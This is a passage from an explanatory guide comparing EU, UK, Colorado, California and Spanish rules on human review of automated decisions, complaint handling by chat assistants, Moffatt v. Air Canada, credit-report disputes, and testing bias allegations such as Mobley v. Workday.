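Suspected fraud is more urgent, because a dishonest driver may keep overcharging customers while the case waits. Uber could have held back the disputed fare and left the account open until a reviewer had looked at the route. The driver may have had a reason for the route that was missing from the software's data, such as a closed road. Or Uber could have suspended the account and had a person review every suspension the same day, without waiting for a complaint. That would have limited the driver's loss of income but would not have satisfied Article 22 unless one of the exceptions applied, because the first decision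 would still have been fully automated.

The AP's second finding also concerns a trigger, because a driver who does not know that software closed the account has less reason to ask for human review. A company that says too little about its automated decisions will probably receive fewer objections and may mistake this for evidence that the decisions are good.

### The UK's looser rule

On 5 February 2026 the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the new approach as permission with safeguards. An organisation no longer needs a contract, a law or consent to make a significant decision by software alone. Instead, it has to tell people about such decisions and enable them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

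The old prohibition still applies in two areas. Decisions that use sensitive data need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal basis. An organisation also cannot let software decide alone if it relies on a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a short list of purposes in the law, such as preventing crime or protecting vulnerable people.

Under the new UK rules, the automation in Uber's old system would not by itself have been unlawful, at least if it involved no sensitive data. Uber would still have had to tell drivers about the automated decisions, so the AP's second finding would have counted against it.

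The act sets no deadline for human review, though the ICO's draft guidance suggests one month. Ministers can set the timing by regulation, and can also specify which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful and which decisions count as significant. The scope of the right could therefore change without a new act of Parliament.

A police force can withhold the usual information and rights for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, even if nobody requests it. This makes sense because a suspect cannot contest a decision that the police are keeping secret. The test is easier for the intelligence services, whose decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result, even if nobody uses it.

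### Colorado and the cost of a review

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the state's 2024 AI law, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

The law is broader than Article 22 in one respect, because it also covers decisions that software doesn't make alone. It applies if the software's output materially influences a decision, for example by scoring or ranking applicants. A company therefore can't avoid the law by having a manager approve each score.

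When a decision is bad for the applicant, the company has 30 days to explain it and the software's role in it. The applicant can then ask for human review. The law sets no deadline for the review, and the 30 days alone may be too long. A rental applicant rejected by a landlord's software could receive the explanation after another tenant has moved in.

The law also lets people correct false data, but it does not require companies to correct opinions, predictions or scores. In Colorado, the nurse could have the false licence removed, but not her score of 41. To contest the score, she would have to ask for a review of a decision based on it, such as a refusal to hire her.

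The law has broad exclusions. Insurers that follow a separate state law on algorithms count as complying. Most health care providers are exempt except when they act as employers, and schools can use their existing appeal procedures. The law covers employment only if it creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so a driver working as an independent contractor would probably have no right to a review. The law also excludes activities related to fraud prevention technology, but it is unclear whether that means all such technology or only the controls that other laws require.

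The most important limit is that a company must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law does not define. The 2024 law that it replaces would have required human review on appeal where technically feasible, unless an appeal was not in the person's interest. The new standard may therefore let a company refuse a review that is feasible but costs more than it wants to spend.

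Suppose a lender receives 100 requests to review refused loans. Each review costs 40 dollars, and ten of them overturn the refusal. The lender spends 4,000 dollars and earns 300 dollars on each of the ten new loans, so it loses 1,000 dollars. But each of the ten borrowers would otherwise have paid 2,000 dollars more to another lender, so the reviews save them 20,000 dollars in total.

A lender can refuse to offer reviews if "commercially reasonable" refers only to its own accounts, but the reviews are clearly worthwhile if the term also covers borrowers' losses. American commercial law often uses a third standard, the practice of comparable businesses. That could protect borrowers if most lenders offer reviews, but it would set a very low standard if none do.

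The words "to the extent" help applicants somewhat, because they suggest that cost can limit how elaborate a review is but cannot always excuse having no review. A lender might, for example, check documents without holding a hearing. A company would also struggle to argue that its software is impossible to review, because developers must supply instructions for human review where applicable.

The state's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the right to review by 1 January 2027, the day the law starts to apply. The process must include written comments and at least one public hearing. The bill lists "materially influence" as a term the attorney general may explain, but doesn't list "commercially reasonable". If the rules leave that phrase undefined, companies will have to decide for themselves what it means.

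Companies may face little risk if they read the law in their own favour. Only the attorney general can enforce the right to human review, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under this law if a company refuses one. If a violation can be fixed, the company normally gets 60 days to do so, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the first budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work and assumed it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

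### California's choice between opting out and appealing

The California Privacy Protection Agency completed the state's rules on automated decision-making in September 2025. Businesses that already used automated decision-making have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. They cover decisions about financial services, housing, education, health care and work, including the work of independent contractors.

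Unlike the other laws, California's rules give people a right to opt out of automated decisions. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the result. Many businesses will probably choose the appeal because it is likely to be cheaper, since anyone might opt out but only people unhappy with the result have a reason to appeal.

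The rules make large exceptions for work and education. A business does not have to offer either option when it uses software only to assess whether a job applicant or a student can do the work, or only to allocate work or pay, as long as the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The nurse might therefore have no right to a human review of her score in California. A driver whose account the software closed would have a stronger claim, because the exceptions do not extend to suspending or dismissing contractors, which the rules cover.

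The table compares the four laws.

| Law | What triggers human review | Who must ask | Deadline | Main exceptions | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Nobody, if the prohibition applies; otherwise the affected person | Before the decision, or normally one month after a request | Contract, authorising law or explicit consent, all with safeguards | National data protection authorities and courts |
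| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | The same kind of decision, once it has been contested | The affected person | None in the act; one month in draft guidance | Stricter rules for sensitive data; separate rules for police and intelligence services | The ICO and courts |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | A bad outcome that software materially influenced | The affected person | None for the review; 30 days for the explanation | Reviews that are not commercially reasonable; many insurers and health care providers | The attorney general only |
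| California's privacy rules | A significant decision without human involvement | The affected person | 15 business days to act on an opt-out; 45 days to answer an appeal, with a possible extension to 90 | Many hiring, admission, work allocation and pay decisions | The privacy agency and the attorney general |

A company that operates in all four places could use one rule: tell everyone when software has influenced a serious decision against them, and have a human reviewer check the decision on request. This would exceed the legal minimum in some places, but staff wouldn't have to work out which law applies before answering a complaint. In the EU, the company would also need to check that an exception allows fully automated decisions before using the software.

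### Two changes in EU law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The three exceptions would stay, but an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

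That last point could make a big difference, because a bank that has loan officers finds it hard to argue today that automated refusals are necessary when its staff could decide instead. Under the proposal, the availability of staff would no longer defeat that argument. People could still ask for human intervention afterwards, so the EU would move closer to the UK's approach. The 2016 wording applies until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on and adopt a new one.

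Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems in areas such as employment, credit and public benefits. The right applies if the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain what part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if a human made the final decision. It does not give the person a right to have the decision reconsidered, but the explanation can help them see what is wrong with it and write a better complaint.

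The starting date for the right to an explanation under Article 86 is not entirely clear. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which kept the August 2026 date, but it depends on the postponed rules that define which systems are high-risk. A person who asks for an explanation before December 2027 may therefore find the right hard to enforce. An organisation that already has to explain automated decisions under the GDPR gains little by waiting to comply with Article 86.

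### Should review come before the decision or after?

Verdier holds that a person should review a case before the software cuts off someone's income. Under the UK's rule, a right to challenge the decision afterwards is generally enough. The disagreement is partly about cost and partly about how many of the people who suffer a wrong decision will object to it.

Suppose a ride-hailing platform's software proposes 10,000 account closures a year, and 500 of them are wrong. Reviewing all 10,000 beforehand, at 6 dollars each, costs 60,000 dollars. If the platform instead reviews only the closures that drivers dispute, perhaps 400 drivers will object, including 100 whose accounts should have stayed open. Those reviews cost only 2,400 dollars, but 400 wrong closures remain.

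Reviewing everything beforehand costs an extra 57,600 dollars and prevents 400 more wrong closures, or 144 dollars per closure prevented. A full-time driver could easily lose more than that in a few days. If each review took longer and cost 30 dollars, preventing a wrong closure would cost 720 dollars, which is still less than many full-time drivers earn in a month. These figures assume that reviewers catch every error. If they caught only half, each prevented closure would cost twice as much.

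The benefit of reviewing every closure beforehand depends heavily on how many wronged drivers would object. If 450 of the 500 did, reviewing everything beforehand would prevent only 50 more wrong closures, at more than 1,000 dollars each. Supporters of later review therefore have good reason to want clear notices and an easy way to object. The case for later review is weak where people don't know that software made the decision, as the AP found with Uber's drivers, or where they are afraid to complain.

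Reviewing a decision after it is made lets the affected person add their own facts and lets the software decide quickly. Most successful loan applicants want a quick decision, but speed is mainly a reason to automate approvals. A lender can approve loans instantly and still send every proposed refusal to a person, although some applicants would then wait longer for a refusal.

An objection also takes time to resolve, and some losses during the wait are hard to reverse. A driver who gets an account back after a month has still lost a month's income. Compensation can make up for some of this, but none of the four laws makes it automatic when a reviewer overturns a decision.

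The EU's Platform Work Directive uses both approaches, with earlier review for account closures and later review for most other decisions. This suits the Uber case because a driver whose account is closed loses income immediately, while a driver who disputes the pay for one trip can keep working during the review.

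## When should a complaint or legal question go to a person?

An everyday dispute with a chatbot, such as one over a late refund, can start a legal deadline even where the laws on automated decisions do not apply. This often happens without the customer using the word "complaint".

### Recognising a complaint

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms in the UK, defines a complaint as "any oral or written expression of dissatisfaction, whether justified or not", about a financial service or a failure to provide one. It can come from the customer or someone acting for them. It must allege that the customer has suffered, or may suffer, financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. Under most of the complaint-handling rules, it must also concern something that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers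 and firms, has the power to examine.

*A Practical Guide to Financial Ombudsman Service Claims* (Temple and Airey, 2025) describes this definition as intentionally very broad. The customer doesn't have to write formally, be right or ask for anything. The firm normally has eight weeks from receiving a complaint to send its final response, so if a chat assistant mistakes a complaint for a question, the firm loses part of that time.

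The table applies the definition to some invented messages to a bank.

| Message | Does it start the deadline? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "When will my refund arrive?" | No | It is a question and expresses no dissatisfaction |
| "I've asked three times about my refund and now I'm overdrawn." | Yes | Dissatisfaction and a financial loss |
| "I'm not complaining, but your app locked me out and I couldn't pay my rent." | Yes | It does not matter what the customer calls it |
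| "If you don't unfreeze my account by Friday, I'll lose the flat." | Yes | A loss that may still happen counts |
| "Dad has been in tears over this charge." | Probably | Distress, but the bank should check that the father wants help |
| "Your new logo is ugly." | No | Dissatisfaction without loss, distress or inconvenience |

The software should look for dissatisfaction combined with a consequence, because a search for "complain" would find only the third message, in which the customer denies complaining. It should send doubtful cases to a person. If checking a chat costs £2 and missing a complaint costs £100, then by the cost formula given earlier, a person should check any chat with more than a 2% chance of containing a complaint. The deadline should run from the day the message arrives, as with correction requests.

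Some doubtful cases will turn out not to be complaints. Mondaq's *When is a complaint a complaint under DISP* discusses Davis v Lloyds Bank, in which the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that a customer had made no complaint about a 2005 interest-rate swap. It took two courts to settle that question, so a chat assistant should not decide such cases alone.

A firm still has these duties if it buys its chat assistant from another company. Under *DISP 1* (2021), the complaints chapter of the FCA's rulebook, a firm that outsources an activity remains responsible for what its supplier does.

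Spain's customer service law, Ley 10/2025, defines a complaint even more broadly, as any statement to customer service that a product or service was defective or that the company did not honour an offer (BOE, 2025). The customer does not have to allege a loss. Whether the company labels these messages "complaints", "incidents" or "feedback", it normally has 15 working days to resolve them, and five days to answer those about billing.

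### Data protection complaints in the UK

UK organisations must also have a procedure for complaints about how they handle personal data. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) apply the new duties to complaints received from 19 June 2026, and the ICO's *How to deal with data protection complaints* (2026) allows no exemptions.

An organisation must acknowledge each complaint within 30 days, make appropriate enquiries, keep the person informed and report the outcome without undue delay. As Lewis Silkin's *Handling data protection complaints under the DUAA* (2026) explains, people must now complain to the organisation before they go to the ICO. A chat assistant that fails to recognise a complaint can therefore also delay the complainant's access to the regulator.

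The 30 days start on the day after the complaint arrives. If they end on a weekend or public holiday, the organisation has until the next working day. For a complaint received on Friday 19 June 2026, the 30th day is Sunday 19 July, so the organisation has until Monday 20 July.

AI can acknowledge a complaint. The ICO's *What do we do when we receive a complaint?* (2026) allows automatic replies to complaints made by email or live chat. But the duty to investigate begins on receipt, so an organisation that sends an automatic reply and doesn't read the complaint until day 30 has started too late. The ICO also recommends recording the date, the acknowledgement, relevant conversations, the outcome and any action taken.

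A data protection complaint doesn't need a special form either, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK ICO explains the Data (Use and Access) Act's new data protection* (2026). The nurse's message about her false licence could therefore count as both a complaint and a correction request. The platform should work to the correction deadline, because acknowledging the message on day 30 would leave almost no time to correct her profile.

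### The right to reach a human agent

Ley 10/2025 also bans companies from using automated answering as their only form of customer service. A customer who phones or writes electronically can ask for a person at any point. Companies must answer 95% of these requests in under three minutes on average. A customer who is unhappy with the agent can ask for a supervisor or a quality department, which must respond during the same conversation, or on the same working day if a transfer within three minutes is impossible.

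The law covers companies of any size that supply basic services such as water, energy and passenger transport. It also covers other consumer businesses with at least 250 workers, more than 50 million euros in annual turnover or a balance sheet above 43 million euros. Banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first. The law is already in force, but companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt (Salvador, 2026, *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención*).

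Under the three-minute rule, a company that receives 10,000 requests for a person in a day could leave 500 customers waiting much longer and still meet the target. But the law forbids the company to cut customers off because the wait is long, or to close a complaint just because its own deadline has passed.

A narrower EU-wide right covers financial contracts made at a distance. Arthur Cox's *Distance marketing reforms* explains that a consumer dealing with a chatbot or an automated adviser can ask for human intervention, mainly before signing the contract. The new rules have applied since 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). The right is meant to help people understand what they are buying, so it may not help a customer who disputes a charge two years later.

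Where these rights apply, asking for a person is enough to trigger escalation. The chat assistant may offer to solve the problem while the customer waits, but it should not make them reject more answers before transferring them. Organisations elsewhere could sensibly adopt the same rule, since a customer who asks for a person has often already found that the assistant can't help.

### Legal questions, threats and official letters

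A complaint may also contain a legal question or a threat, and official letters sometimes arrive through customer service channels. The routes below are based on common legal practice.

| What arrives | Who takes the case | What the AI may still say | What to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for legal advice | A complaint handler for questions about the organisation's own process; an independent adviser for the customer's legal position | Published policies, how to complain and where to get independent advice | The chat and the version of any policy it quoted |
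| A threat to sue | A lawyer, while a complaint handler continues with the complaint | That it has passed the message on, and when to expect a reply; no admissions, denials or offers | The disputed output, the data and system version behind it, all messages and staff notes |
| A regulator's letter | The compliance or data protection officer, with a lawyer | That it has received the letter | The letter, its date of arrival and all records within its scope |
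| A court order | A lawyer on the same day, with someone who can carry it out | That it has passed the order on, with no comment on its meaning | The order, the time of arrival, the records it covers and proof of compliance |

A chat assistant can quote a refund policy, but it should not tell customers whether they have a legal case against the company that runs it. If the nurse asks whether her score is unlawful discrimination, "no" could discourage a valid claim, and "yes" could become evidence against the platform. The assistant should say it can't advise her, suggest her union or a law centre, and send the allegation to a person.

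Many people who threaten to sue never do, but saving the records costs so little that the organisation can do it for every threat. In England, once litigation is contemplated, lawyers must tell their clients to preserve relevant documents. US federal courts can penalise a party that loses electronic records it should have kept for expected litigation. An organisation that automatically deletes chats after 30 days therefore has to stop that deletion for the relevant chats.

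A legal threat that names a solicitor, gives a filing date or makes a formal demand justifies calling a lawyer the same day, while one like "I should sue you people" can go to a complaint handler first. Either kind may also be a complaint. For example, "I'll sue you for the £500 you cost me" meets the FCA's definition, so the eight-week deadline for responding keeps running while the lawyers consider their reply.

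Criminals forge court orders and requests from authorities to obtain personal data. Before releasing anything, the reviewer should also confirm that an official letter is genuine, using contact details from the court's or regulator's own website.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. It also linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the refund within a week.

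In February 2023, Moffatt emailed Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still got no refund. The complaint had reached a person, but that person either could not or would not correct the mistake for the customer.

Moffatt took the case to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no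 reason to check one part of the site against another.

He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages plus interest and tribunal fees. (The ticket prices in the decision add up to ten dollars more than the total he used, so the damages were probably ten dollars too low.)

The airline also relied on contract terms without supplying them, so Rivers rejected that defence. He accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 per flight because the airline gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been.

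The decision does not bind other courts, but it rests on ordinary negligence law rather than a special rule about AI, so a company should expect to be held responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. Anyone reviewing a dispute about a chatbot's answer needs the original chat and the power to honour the answer. If Air Canada's staff had been able to approve such refunds up to $1,000, that employee could have settled the dispute in the reply.

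### Credit-report disputes in the United States

Automated dispute handling is much older than chatbots. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in their credit reports. Since the 1990s, it has also required the nationwide credit bureaus to run an automated system that lenders use to report the results of their checks.

A bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and up to 15 more if the person sends further relevant information during that time. Within five business days, it must notify the lender or other company that supplied the data and pass on all relevant information. If nobody can verify the disputed item, the bureau must delete or correct it.

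The bureaus send disputes through a shared system called e-OSCAR, which uses short standard codes for common problems, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found that the bureaus generally did not pass on the documents people mailed them. A person could send proof that they had repaid a loan, but the lender would see only a code and compare it with its own records, which might contain the original error.

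In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million for similar failures, after finding that the company had ignored documents people sent with their disputes and let deleted errors return to their reports. The CFPB also sued Experian that month, alleging that the company ran sham investigations and accepted lenders' answers uncritically.

So a bureau can meet the 30-day deadline in every case without anyone looking at the evidence. An AI system that summarises complaints for reviewers could cause the same problem. If the summary leaves out the attached receipt, a reviewer who sees only the summary may confirm the mistake.

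### Recognising customers in distress

Some customers need help from a person before they have complained. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that the UK bank NatWest developed for people reporting fraud, scams or disputed payments. The agent asks questions, classifies the case and routes it to a specialist team. A second agent looks for reasons to end the automated chat, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable, and directs the customer to other help, for example a specialist team's phone line.

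Both precision and recall exceeded 90% in all the main handoff scenarios. Precision is the share of handoffs that were necessary, and recall is the share of necessary handoffs that the agent made. If both were exactly 90% and 50,000 customers needed a person, the agent would miss 5,000 of them and hand over 5,000 others who didn't.

The results may be worse with real customers. The researchers measured handoffs using a set of trigger phrases, and people in distress may use different words. In the healthcare tests described earlier, search rules caught every expected phrase but none of the paraphrases. A language model should do better than a search rule, but the NatWest study doesn't report separate results for unexpected wording.

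The researchers tested the classification on about 3,000 synthetic cases, in which a language model played a customer based on a real phone transcript. With GPT-5, accuracy was 30.6% higher than with the bank's old phone menu. When the bank's own experts chatted with the agent, the average gain was 16%. The two tests may have used different models, but the smaller gain with the experts is a reason not to rely on synthetic customers alone.

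An AI grader agreed with human experts on 79% to 92% of yes-or-no ratings for qualities such as factual accuracy, but on only about 60% for empathy and frustration. Agreement by chance could be around 50%, so the grader's ratings of customer frustration are of little use. The researchers suggest that people may need to check emotionally sensitive cases in live use.

The agent's safety filters also block messages that are not in English. The FCA's definition of a complaint has no language requirement, so a blocked message in Polish could be a complaint. A bank using such a filter needs to send these messages to someone who can read them.

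Rule-based checks can also make an agent look safer than it is. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 500 simulated customer service scenarios. GPT-5.4 passed the rule-based checks in 90.6% of them. Five AI judges passed it in 45% on average, with individual judges ranging from 33.8% to 58.6%. The rules checked whether the agent had used the necessary tools and reached the end of the conversation, but could not check whether it was right to transfer a customer to a person. Newer models may score higher, but a bank would still need people to read a sample of real chats to find missed transfers.

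### Complaints written by AI

Customers also use AI, which can turn a few angry sentences into a long formal complaint within minutes. Lewis (2026) reports in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* that a Welsh council's social services have noticed more complaints that were probably written this way.

Complaints are also rising. The Ukrainian news article *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026) describes research by Chris Schmitz on 84 possible surges in 11 jurisdictions. In most of them, the numbers were roughly flat until 2022 and then rose faster and faster. Complaints to the UK's housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, and those to the CFPB rose fivefold.

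Schmitz does not claim that AI directly caused these increases, and other causes are likely. Most complaints to the CFPB concern credit reports, and credit repair companies were filing disputes in bulk before ChatGPT existed. Complaints to the UK's Property Ombudsman were over 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024, but *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) also mentions housing reform and greater awareness of rights.

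AI-written complaints can also take longer to handle. A caseworker for a Labour MP says half the emails her office receives involve AI, and that requests and complaints have become harder and slower to read (Сизов, 2026, *Державні органи Великої Британії борються з шквалом скарг, згенерованих чат-ботами*). AI-written complaints may also contain legal arguments and threats that the customer would not have thought of. If half of all complaints mention a lawsuit, it is no longer useful to send every one of those straight to a lawyer, which is another reason to check for details such as a filing date.

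A small increase in complaints can cause long waits. Suppose five handlers can each close 20 complaints a week, and 90 arrive each week. If AI raises arrivals to 120, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After 40 weeks, 800 complaints are waiting, and a new one takes eight weeks to reach a handler, which is the FCA's whole time limit.

These delays affect everyone in the queue, including people who wrote their own complaints. But the queue used to be shorter partly because complaining was difficult, and Schmitz's research suggests that some of the new claims are legitimate and would otherwise have failed. People who write poorly or know little English may gain the most from using AI. Rejecting complaints because they look AI-written would shut these people out again, and the FCA's definition of a complaint makes no exception for AI-written ones.

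A better approach is to make each complaint quicker to handle and deal with urgent ones first. The ICO suggests asking people what outcome they want, which can reduce a six-page letter to a request for an apology or a corrected record. In the example, a sixth handler would also stop the backlog from growing, but clearing the complaints already waiting would take extra staff.

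## What should an allegation of bias set in motion?

An allegation of bias should lead to two inquiries, one into whether the organisation treated this person wrongly and one into whether its system treats a group of people differently. The answers can differ because a system that scores women and men equally on average can still misjudge one woman, and a system that disadvantages women also rejects some women who would have failed a fair test.

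The nurse who scored 41 suspects that the hiring platform's system marks women down for career breaks. Her file might show that the false licence lowered her score, but that would not settle whether the system penalises breaks. Comparing thousands of other scores might reveal a gap between women and men, but would not show whether she lost any shifts because of it.

Her suspicion concerns what US lawyers call disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. (Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of their sex, race or another protected characteristic.) A penalty for career breaks applies to everyone but affects mostly women, who take more breaks. It may still be lawful, because a US employer can defend such a rule as job-related and necessary for the business. UK law has a similar defence for what it calls indirect discrimination.

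### What each inquiry needs

| | The person | The group |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would she have had a different result without the suspected bias? | Do comparable people in different groups get different results, and does the system cause the gap? |
| Records | Her CV, profile and score; the system's version and settings; files of similar applicants; who acted on the score | All applications over a set period, including rejected ones; scores and final outcomes; the job applied for; group membership; dates of system changes |
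| Who leads | An investigator who had no part in the decision or in building the system | A data analyst, with an equality lawyer and someone who knows the job |
| What to suspend | Her score, at once | The suspect feature, once the evidence reaches a level set in advance |

An investigator can repeat a software decision with one detail changed, which is impossible with a human recruiter. Suppose the nurse's CV scores 60 with the correct licence, and 72 when the investigator also fills the career break with work. The break then lowers her score by 12 points. Adding the same break to men's CVs would show whether their scores fall as much. Some models give different scores to the same CV, so the investigator should run each version perhaps 20 times and compare the averages.

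Changing only the name or the stated sex is a weaker test, because a women's football team or a girls' school would still reveal the applicant's sex.

### Testing for a group difference

Suppose 60 of 200 women (30%) and 100 of 250 men (40%) pass a screen. The four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978, compares each group's pass rate with that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and the ratio here is 0.75.

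The analyst should also check whether chance could explain the gap. If women and men had the same chance of passing, the best estimate of it would be the overall rate, 160 out of 450, or 35.6%. The gap between the two groups would then typically vary by

√(0.356 × 0.644 × (1/200 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.045

The actual gap of 0.10 is about 2.2 times this figure, so z is 2.2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. Analysts often use a cut-off of 5%, which corresponds to a z of 1.96.

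With a tenth of the cases, 6 of 20 women and 10 of 25 men pass. The ratio is still 0.75, but z is only about 0.7, and chance would produce a gap this large nearly half the time. If one more woman had passed, the ratio would be 0.88 and the screen would satisfy the four-fifths rule.

Very large samples have the opposite problem. If 39.5% of 100,000 women and 40% of 100,000 men pass, z is 2.3 but the ratio is 0.99. The rule also depends on whether the analyst counts passes or failures. If 90% of women and 98% of men pass, the ratio of 0.92 easily satisfies the rule, yet women fail five times as often as men.

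Neither check explains the cause of a gap. Suppose the 450 applicants in the first example wanted two kinds of job:

| Job | Women who passed | Men who passed | Pass rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 30 of 150 | 25 of 125 | 20% |
| General ward | 30 of 50 | 75 of 125 | 60% |
| Total | 60 of 200 | 100 of 250 | 30% for women, 40% for men |

Women and men do equally well in each job, and the whole gap arises because a larger share of the women applied for the harder one. Combining jobs can also hide a real gap, so the analyst should compare applicants for similar jobs.

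One complaint can't settle any of this. The complainant knows that she failed, but so did 60% of the men. Even if bias caused the entire gap in the first example, only about 20 of the 140 women who failed would have passed without it, and the individual inquiry has to work out whether the complainant is one of those 20. A single complaint can still lead an investigator to the cause, such as a rule in the settings that deducts points for career breaks.

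### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over AI hiring shows how long it can take to test an allegation. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and that every application failed. He says he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2024). His CV lists his 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, which gives clues to his age and race.

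A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that no person read the application, but not that the software discriminated. The number of rejections is also hard to interpret. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024: more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and more than 27 million job offers. If every application had the same chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would get no offers. Among millions of applicants, this would happen to many people, though real chances vary with the applicant and the job.

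Mobley sued in February 2023. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed but dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. A court at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she ruled only that the claims were plausible.

In May 2025, the District Court in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective action on age discrimination. For this provisional approval, they needed only substantial allegations that the same system had affected them all. According to the order, they must eventually prove a significant disparity, the specific practice behind it and a causal link between the two.

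HR Dive reports that Workday then argued that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, a view that two federal appeals courts share. Lin let the claim continue, and in July 2026 she refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify a class action that also covers race, sex and disability.

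Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the latest filings, dated 10 November 2026. Workday opposes the class action and wants to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI features scored or ranked them. It also says that the data the two sides exchanged contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

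In one argument, Workday compares employers that had switched on a disputed feature with employers that had not. The plaintiffs reported rejection or silence from 112 employers in the first group and nearly 500 in the second. If the features caused many rejections, applicants should do worse at employers that had them on. But people who join a lawsuit about rejections have probably been rejected often by both groups, so this comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. A better test would compare the pass rates of older and younger applicants at each employer before and after it switched the features on.

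Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### Should the vendor or the employer investigate?

According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that it only supplies software and that employers decided whom to reject. Lin's 2024 ruling explains why that may not protect Workday. US discrimination laws cover employers' agents as well as employers, and an employer cannot avoid liability by delegating hiring. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday acted as an agent, because its software recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin rejected his other theory, that Workday is an employment agency. The law firm Seyfarth, in its *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), sees the agency theory as opening the way to much wider liability for vendors.

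If that theory succeeds, both companies could be liable, so both have a reason to investigate. They also need each other's records. The employer knows which settings it chose and whom it interviewed, while the vendor knows how it trained the model and what happened at other customers.

The vendor may be the only one able to see a pattern. Suppose ten employers each screen 20 women and 25 men, and pass 6 of the women and 10 of the men. Each employer gets a z of 0.7 and could reasonably conclude that it has found no bias. The vendor can combine the ten sets of results and get a z of 2.2, but it would have to check that the employers use the same features and hire for similar jobs. Workday says that each customer configures Workday's tools, and that the three disputed features came from two companies that trained them on different data.

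The employer should normally take the complaint and stay responsible for the reply, since applicants may not know who made the software. Its contract should require the vendor to save the relevant scores and model version at once, and to answer the investigator's questions by a fixed date.

### Do human overseers correct biased recommendations?

Two large experiments suggest that if an organisation sends a bias complaint to the employee who normally checks the system's recommendations, that employee could repeat the bias.

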